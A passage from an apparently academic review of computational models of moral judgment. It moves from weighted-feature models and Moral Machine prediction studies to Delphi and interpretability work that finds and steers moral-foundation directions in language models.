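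The weights also changed from one story to the other. In the syphilis story, a good deed raised the rating by 4.2 points on average, good character by 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.2. In the plane story, a good outcome added 2.9 points, a good deed 1.5 and a good motive only 0.5. The difference is unsurprising, since the deaths of everyone on board are a much worse outcome than a curable disease. But it means the weights describe only these two stories, so nobody could use them to predict what people will think of Mark.

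Within each story, simply adding up the features' effects predicted ratings nearly as well as possible. This accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings of the syphilis story and 34% for the plane story. Including every interaction between features raised these figures only to 51% and 35%. That fuller model reproduces the average rating of each version, so no model based only on the version read could do much better. The remaining variation comes from differences between participants and from chance. Participants' age, sex, education and social status didn't explain it, but for the plane story, including how much they generally cared about motives, duties and outcomes raised the variation explained to about 40%.

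The three inputs are less basic than they look, because classifying the deed as bad is already close to a verdict. In a pretest to check that the stories worked, the researchers asked readers how "immoral" and "wrong" each component was. The model describes how people combine a judgment of lying with other impressions, but it doesn't explain why lying seems bad.

Some proposals would use the model in machines. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, which is about programs that help doctors make decisions, presents it as better in many respects than two other models of moral judgment. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* applies it to the workplace. A hospital program could easily add up three scores, but someone would first have to decide whether withholding a diagnosis counts as a lie and how bad a lie is. The program would probably also need different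 weights for different kinds of decision.

### Whom the car should save

The Moral Machine website collected far more data than any laboratory could. In its main task, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and people choose which of two groups the car should kill. The groups are drawn from twenty types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog. Some are passengers and others are pedestrians, who may be crossing legally or illegally.

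*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reduced the characters and circumstances to 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts as female and as a doctor. The model adds up the weighted features of the characters each option would save. It then puts the difference between the two sums into the same formula we used for Mark, which gives the probability that a person will tell the car to swerve.

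The researchers chose the features, but the model estimates separate weights for each person. A typical session has only 13 dilemmas, fewer than the number of features. To learn something about a person from so few choices, the model assumes that people in the same group, such as a country, have similar weights. It also learns which weights are correlated, since someone who cares a lot about saving babies probably also cares about saving pregnant women.

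To test the model, Kim and colleagues used people's first eight choices to predict their other five. The predictions improved as the model was given data from more people. A version that treated each person separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use one person's choices to help predict another's. The model's predictions were also least certain for the dilemmas that people took longest to answer, which suggests that this uncertainty partly reflects how difficult people find a choice. Kim and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones, but not with an estimate of the best possible accuracy.

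In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) estimated the ceiling on prediction using about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model gave each character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network, a program that can learn almost any combination of features, but its predictions come without explanations.

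| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Both, with further principles and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network (more than 3,000 parameters) | 76.8% |
| Most common choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is the highest accuracy any model could reach. Someone who knew the most common choice in every dilemma would still be wrong about a fifth of the time, because people disagree. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the model with 22 weights achieves about 84% of the possible improvement over a coin toss, and the network about 88%. The true maximum is probably a little lower, because this estimate comes from the same choices it was supposed to predict, so the models may be even closer to it.

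### What the simple model missed

The network was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the model with 22 weights. To find out what the simple model had missed, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most.

Comparing the simple model directly with people's choices would have been misleading, because some of the largest differences probably came from errors in the data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, at most about a quarter of participants chose to kill the people. The network was trained on all of these dilemmas, so the one strange result hardly affected it.

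Many of the largest differences between the models involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one of these dilemmas, the simple model predicted that 70% of participants would let the car hit the person, but only 30% did. In the model, the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the person's higher value. The researchers therefore added a principle that people come before animals, regardless of other circumstances. They added similar principles for other contrasts, such as young against old, and later included interactions.

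The first set of new principles raised overall accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.0%. A model can therefore predict most choices well and still lack a principle that matters a great deal in a few cases, so high accuracy does not show that a list of basic perceptions is complete.

Agrawal and colleagues tested some of their discoveries in new experiments. In one, people chose whether to save a human or a dog. They saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. Participants didn't seem to fully extend the priority of humans over animals to criminals.

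Another experiment compared two dilemmas. In the first, people chose between a child and an old adult. In the second, each side also included another adult. If people added up the characters' values, the extra adults would cancel out. They roughly did when the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save that side if an adult was there too. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the rules but expect an adult to know better.

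This last result links the Moral Machine to the research on blame, because people seem to consider who was responsible for crossing. Otherwise, most of the features are facts about the characters, such as age and sex, rather than perceptions of harm or unfairness. Somebody dies whichever option people choose, and people are asked what the car should do, not whether anybody did wrong. We therefore can't infer from the high accuracy how well a similar model would predict judgments of theft, incest or Mark's decision.

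### Working out an intention

All these models start from features that someone has already identified. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) built a model that infers one important feature, the agent's intention, from the agent's actions (*Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*).

The model uses an influence diagram, a graph with arrows from an agent's choice to the events it causes and from those events to the things the agent cares about. It assumes that the agent acts rationally, and it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if removing the effect would also remove the reason to act. In the trolley cases, this test gives the same result as Mikhail's steps, which is that the bystander intends to put the large man in the trolley's path but doesn't intend the death on the side track.

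Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the model to explain people's judgments of intention and permissibility in familiar and new trolley cases. Its advantage is that it derives the agent's intention from the structure of the case, not from ratings by people who may already have condemned the agent.

The researchers still have to draw the graph and decide what the agent values. This is easy in a trolley case, where five people live or die, but harder in Mark's. If he values only profit, the distress is an unintended side effect. If he also resents Georgie for being popular with the customers, the distress might be part of his aim. The same action fits both descriptions, so the model would need more information about him, such as whether he would have kept Georgie if the software had cost as much as her salary.

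### Duties learned from ethicists

Psychologists use such models to predict what ordinary people think, but some computer scientists want programs that make good decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 systems built or designed for this purpose.

Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and their collaborators built two early examples. In a program called Jeremy, the user entered how much pleasure each action would bring each person and how likely that pleasure was (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020, *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*). The program then recommended the action with the greatest net pleasure, though its creators admitted that this could conflict with obvious moral intuitions. A later system scored how far an action fulfilled or violated each of several duties, using whole numbers, and added up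 the scores.

With these systems, someone has to decide how much each duty counts. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson describe a program that helps find a principle through a dialogue with ethicists. Suppose a patient refuses to take a prescribed medicine on time, and a care robot can either tell the doctor or say nothing. Telling the doctor may prevent harm, while saying nothing respects the patient's wishes. Ethicists describe cases like this in terms of the duties involved and say which action is better. The program then looks for a principle that fits all their answers. For example, it might find that the robot should tell the doctor whenever the possible harm is serious, and otherwise respect the patient's wishes.

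The ethicists supply both the features and the correct answers, and the program learns how to weigh the features. In one test of 140 questions, ethicists agreed with the system's judgment on 123, or 88%. This is some evidence against Ross's view that no formula can settle conflicts between duties, at least within a narrow field such as giving medicine. But we can't tell how close 88% is to the best possible score without knowing how often ethicists agree with one another on the same questions.

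A principle that ethicists agree on may still fail to predict other people's intuitions. Patients might consistently dislike a robot that reports them to the doctor, even if every ethicist approves. The principle would then be a poor model of the patients' moral judgments, whether or not the robot should follow it.

### Learning when the weights change

The agent-deed-consequence experiments suggest that a useful model needs different weights for different situations. A modeler could write separate sets for medicine, traffic and business, but would then have to decide where one kind of situation ends and another begins.

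*Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a way to learn moral contexts from human data, using statistical clustering and language models. The number of clusters that worked best varied from 7 to 14, depending on the language model and the wording of the prompt. This variation is a reason not to treat any particular number as a fact about the human mind, though the clusters may still be useful for prediction.

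### Measuring how hard a case is

A model can also have just a few dimensions, none of them moral features. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral problems by their breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of parties someone considers separately, plus the number of direct connections between them. Depth is how many steps ahead the person follows the consequences.

Both take effort, and the simplest version of the model gives the cost as:

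Cost = αb + βbH^p

Here b is breadth, H is depth, and the other letters are constants. Suppose, for illustration, that the constants are all 1 and a person can manage a total effort of 60. If she considers only Mark, Georgie and Pitt, and connects Mark to each of the other two, the breadth is 5 and she can look 11 steps ahead. If she also includes the three employees who stay, each connected to Mark, the breadth rises to 11 and she can look only 4 steps ahead.

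Kanwal and colleagues use an example about an online community to show how this can affect a decision. A moderator can punish two extremists, or can also punish a third person who connects them with moderate members. Punishing all three seems better if the moderator looks two steps ahead, but worse if he looks ten steps ahead, because resentment builds up and spreads. A moderator who treats the three as a single group can't choose the better option of punishing only the extremists, however far ahead he looks.

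On this view, people with the same values can disagree because one considers more parties and another considers later consequences. Kanwal and colleagues also interpret moral theories as different ways to use limited effort. For example, a utilitarian considers many people in moderate depth, while someone who follows virtue ethics relies on habits that don't require working out any consequences.

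Breadth and depth can't replace harm, unfairness or responsibility, because they describe how demanding a problem is, not what makes an act wrong. The model can't recommend anything until someone supplies a measure of how good each outcome is. The fair and unfair versions of Mark's decision involve the same people and can have the same breadth and depth, so a reader could find them equally easy to think through but condemn only the unfair one.

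## Moral dimensions in language models

The models in the previous section depend on features or duties that somebody chose. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to specify that harm or unfairness matters. If its judgments are much like people's, it may not need a short list of moral dimensions, or it may have formed one by itself.

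### Labelled rules and learned verdicts

For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), annotators labelled everyday rules of conduct on dimensions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, count it among the early text-based work on commonsense moral judgments and social norms. Such labels show which aspects of a rule people can identify when asked, but not which aspects, if any, led people to accept the rule.

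Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, did not use set dimensions. A user typed in an action, and the program answered with a verdict such as "it's okay". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. Delphi learned its verdicts from human judgments that the researchers collected in a dataset called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Its answers matched human judgments about 90% of the time, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. As with the Moral Machine, we would need to know how often people agree with one another to tell how good that figure is.

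Delphi could take some account of context. It rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, including on a workday, but as acceptable during a meeting. It had more trouble with acts that might be illegal, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Its creators remarked that being in a hurry should never excuse this.

Delphi also misjudged quantities. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it found spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 or even $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. The verdicts get harsher as the sum grows, so Delphi had apparently learned that spending can be excessive, but not how much is excessive. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* notes that it also called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Visitors to the website soon got it to give racist, sexist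 and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

An explicit principle could correct some of these errors. For example, a rule that haste never excuses a traffic offence would correct the error about the red light. But people may forgive a driver who runs a red light in an emergency, or a parent who steals to feed hungry children, and both would be wrong under a simple rule against breaking the law. Explicit principles could therefore prevent gross errors, while learned judgments could help to recognize exceptions.

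Delphi shows that a program can often predict verdicts without anyone specifying moral dimensions for it. Researchers can't tell from its answers alone whether it formed such dimensions during training, so they have to look inside the model.

### A direction for each foundation

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of the five original moral foundations in these activations. They studied seven open models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow instructions.

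The researchers used about 200 short stories for each foundation and roughly 200 more about breaches of social convention. Some came from an established set, such as one about a girl who laughs at a student for forgetting her lines in a school play. A language model wrote most of the others in the same style. When 39 people rated a sample of the stories on a scale of 1 to 5, they judged the behavior in the new stories about as wrong as in the originals, with averages of 3.31 and 3.45.

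To find the direction for care, the researchers averaged a model's activations for the care stories and subtracted the average for the convention stories:

v(care) = average activation for care − average activation for convention

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for care and (1, 1) for convention. The difference is (3, 0), which gives a care direction of (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. A new text with the activation (3, 5) scores 3 for care, because its second number is multiplied by 0. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

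Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. They had not used these posts to find the directions. If the care direction captures what readers mean by care, posts labelled as care should score higher on it than posts without moral content.

Posts about a foundation tended to score higher than posts without moral content, but not by much. If the scores carried no information, a random post about a foundation would outscore a random post without moral content 50% of the time. Across the base models, the median for the five foundations ranged from 56% for loyalty to 61% for authority. The best base model averaged 66%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the layer at which each direction separated these same posts best. Yu and colleagues say that the models distinguish the foundations in a way that aligns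 with human judgments, but the alignment in these results is weak.

All five directions separated the posts to some degree in every base model, so they don't depend on instruction tuning. Tuning made care much easier to separate in one Llama model but weakened all five directions in one Qwen model. It also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In the smaller one, they pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers before tuning and in 4% afterwards.

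### Five labels, but perhaps three groups

Yu and colleagues argue that these results support pluralism, because the models represent the foundations separately rather than as a single dimension of harm. But subtracting averages gives a direction for almost any set of stories. If the researchers had sorted the stories by five settings, such as kitchens and trains, they would also have found five directions. Nor could they have discovered a sixth foundation this way, because they started with five labels.

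The distances between the foundations are more informative, and roughly divide them into three groups: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, and sanctity stood apart from the others in 12. In one Llama model, for example, loyalty and authority were 0.07 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models.

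This doesn't match the common division of the foundations, which puts care with fairness and sanctity with loyalty and authority. It also doesn't clearly support five separate dimensions. Yu and colleagues warn that the distances don't directly test moral foundations theory as an account of human judgment. They suggest that training which rewards compliance may have brought fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because loyalty and authority were already close in the base models.

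The study also has no direction for dyadic harm, so it leaves out the comparison monists would most want to see. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how their results relate to Gray's theory. One could collect ratings of how wrong and how harmful each story seems, and test whether a single harm direction predicts wrongness for betrayal and incest as well as for cruelty. If it did, separate directions for the five foundations would be compatible with monism, because they might only reflect different kinds of harm.

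### Strengthening and weakening a foundation

A direction can exist in a model without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Yu and colleagues used steering, which means adding some amount of a direction to the activation while the model processes a question:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α strengthens the foundation and a negative one weakens it. In the main tests, the researchers changed an activation by at most 20% of its typical size. They recorded the models' scores on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

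In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to α and fell when α was negative. In the 11 models the researchers checked, steering lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points, so steering didn't work simply by disabling the model. The directions therefore affect the scores, at least at the layers the researchers selected because they responded strongly.

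The main results, however, compare each direction only with the score for its own foundation, which would also rise if the direction made a model agree more with moral statements in general. A more convincing experiment corrected for any general tendency to choose high ratings. The researchers steered 14 models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire about values. Of the 84 value scores, six for each model, 76% changed as the researchers predicted. The models' descriptions of their own politics changed as predicted in only four of the 14.

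Both questionnaires measure which values a model endorses, not how it judges particular acts. A model could endorse loyalty more strongly without judging Mark any differently. To learn whether the directions work like appraisals, researchers would have to steer a model while it judges cases.

### Which changes of context move a verdict

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) studied verdicts on cases more directly. Its dilemmas set a moral rule against another concern. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma with the help of a language model. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

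They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and their variations. Each model answered each version 60 times, with different wordings of the question and both orders of the two options. The effect of a variation is the change in how often a model chooses to break the rule. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 20% of its answers to the original dilemma and in 30% when the hostages are family, the effect is 10 percentage points.

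Most models followed the rule in the original dilemmas. In nearly all of them, the variations made rule-breaking more likely, usually by 5 to 15 points. Models that rarely broke the rule to begin with changed about as much as the others. On average, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect and closeness the smallest.

In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, the order was reversed. Closeness made people 12.2 points more likely to break the rule, vivid suffering 10.5 points and consequences 8.3 points. The strong effect of closeness fits Rai and Fiske's view that people judge acts by what a relationship requires. But the differences are small and come from only 20 dilemmas, so the order could change in a larger survey.

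Sauter and Schirmer also asked whether the models whose judgments of the original dilemmas were closest to people's also changed their judgments most like people when the dilemmas were varied. The table shows the best-matching model from each of six developers. Agreement is the share of original dilemmas in which the model and the survey respondents both favored keeping the rule, both favored breaking it or were both undecided. The correlations show whether a variation changed the model's judgments most in the same dilemmas where it changed people's most.

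| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Correlation: consequences | Correlation: suffering | Correlation: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

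OpenHermes agreed with people least often on the original dilemmas, but its correlations for consequences and suffering were the highest in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people more often, but the cases where closeness affected its judgments were almost unrelated to those where it affected people's. A model can therefore reach many of the same verdicts as people while responding to different features. This is a reason for caution about Delphi's 90%, which measures only whether its verdicts match people's.

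Every variation gave the model a reason to break the rule, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't include morally irrelevant changes for comparison. Some of the effect might therefore come from adding any detail at all. Yang and colleagues did test a change that should be irrelevant, by presenting the same dilemmas either as text or as pictures that included the text. In text, one Llama model chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one life for every ten lost, and 60% of the time when it would save ten for every one lost. With pictures, it acted between 30% and 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. All the models in the study could read the words in the pictures almost perfectly, so they had the relevant facts. The number of lives evidently affects this model's verdicts differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as text or in pictures.

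Sauter and Schirmer then steered the verdicts of a small Llama model. They subtracted its activation for each original dilemma from its activation for the variation and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's activations made it more sensitive to the context in new dilemmas, and subtracting it removed the effect. This is better evidence about judgment than a questionnaire score. But the average gave more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had made rule-breaking more likely, so adding the average for closeness, for example, may partly work by making the model more willing to break rules in general.

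### Predicting one person's choice in six languages

If people's verdicts depend on a few moral concerns, knowing how strongly someone holds each concern should help predict their choices. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, tested this with UniMoral, a dataset of dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some dilemmas came from Reddit, and others were modelled on established psychological tests. People chose between two actions in each dilemma, completed the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a survey of cultural values, and described themselves in their own words.

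Some participants also rated what had influenced their choices. Speakers of all six languages rated morality highest, but this gives little information about which moral concern they had in mind. Sacred values mattered more to Arabic and Hindi speakers than to the others, and politeness mattered more to Chinese speakers.

Kumar and Jurgens then tested whether three fairly small language models could predict each person's choice. The models received one kind of information about the person at a time: questionnaire scores for moral values, cultural values, the self-description, or some of the person's other choices. The moral scores helped most, but the predictions were still not significantly better than chance. Across the study's tasks, the models generally did better in English, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, which the researchers attribute partly to the amount of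 good training data.

The models did better than chance at naming the factor that had most influenced a choice, such as emotions, laws or relationships. Kumar and Jurgens suspect that this task depends more on surface patterns in the language. For example, a dilemma that mentions the police may well suggest the answer "laws", even to a reader who has no idea what the person would do.

The language models may have failed to predict people's choices because moral foundations have little influence on those choices, or because the models can't use a list of scores, especially since the researchers didn't train them for the task. A simple weighted model, like those for the Moral Machine, could help decide between these explanations. If it predicted people's choices from the same questionnaire scores, the problem would lie with the language models. If it failed too, the scores probably contain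 little information about how people choose in these dilemmas.

### Topics, talk and perceptions

A direction found using labelled stories may reflect the topics of those stories. For example, stories about authority tend to mention bosses, teachers and officials, whether or not people judge the acts to be wrong. The brain scan results have the same problem.

Yu and colleagues give several answers. They checked that the stories had similar lengths and that the moral ones weren't uniformly more negative in tone than the others, which rules out some simple explanations but not differences in topic. The directions also worked on Reddit posts that weren't used to find them, though posts about authority presumably mention bosses and officials too. Steering is the strongest answer because it shows that a direction affects what a model does. But strengthening a direction for the topic of bosses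 and officials might also make a model agree more with statements about respect for authority.

Their own analysis of narrower features suggests that topic matters. They broke activations down into many small components and looked for those closest to each foundation's direction. Some results make moral sense. In one Llama model, care split into components for physical suffering and emotional distress. But other components responded to topics that don't involve any impression that somebody did wrong. One classed under authority responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one classed under sanctity responded to text about how the body processes drugs.

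Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined the same Llama model without labelled stories. They gave it 54 moral prompts and recorded which of its neurons, the individual units of the network, were most active. A separate program had described in words what each neuron responds to. About 5% of the active neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third on the list in trolley cases and ninth in other prompts. Some of the other highly ranked neurons had descriptions related to the setting, such as the lever that diverts the trolley.

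Dasdan and colleagues list several possible explanations, including overlap between the words of the prompt and the words a neuron responds to. They also point out that many neurons without ethics-related descriptions could carry out moral reasoning together, so a small share of ethics-related neurons doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part in the verdict. A high rank also doesn't show that a neuron influences the verdict. They propose rewording a case while keeping its moral content the same, and intervening on the neurons to see which ones affect the answer.

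Even a direction that represents more than a topic might reflect how people talk about morality rather than how they judge. Language models learn from human writing, and much moral writing consists of arguments, accusations and excuses. If Haidt is right that people often find their reasons after reaching a verdict, a model could learn the reasons without learning what produced the verdict. It might separate cruelty, betrayal and impurity because people have different words for them, even if every condemnation came from perceiving harm.

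Sanctity is the clearest example. The review by Gray's group found that purity is important in moral talk, but found no good evidence of a separate mental mechanism for it. A model trained on human text should therefore set sanctity apart, as 12 of the 14 models did. Monists and pluralists can both accept this result. Yu and colleagues conclude that their study gives "computational support" to pluralism, but they also say that it describes how language models organize moral concepts, not how those concepts originate in people. Their evidence supports this second, more modest claim much better.

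Mark's decision could provide a stricter test. In one version of the story, Georgie and Pitt have worked harder than the three employees who stay, and in the other, they have worked less hard. The two versions contain almost the same words, so a direction that only tracks mentions of work and reward should score them about equally. A direction that tracks unfairness should score the first version higher, and strengthening it should make the model's verdict on Mark harsher in that version and hardly change it in the other. To learn anything about people, researchers would also have to give many such pairs to human readers and check whether the direction predicts which changes alter their verdicts.
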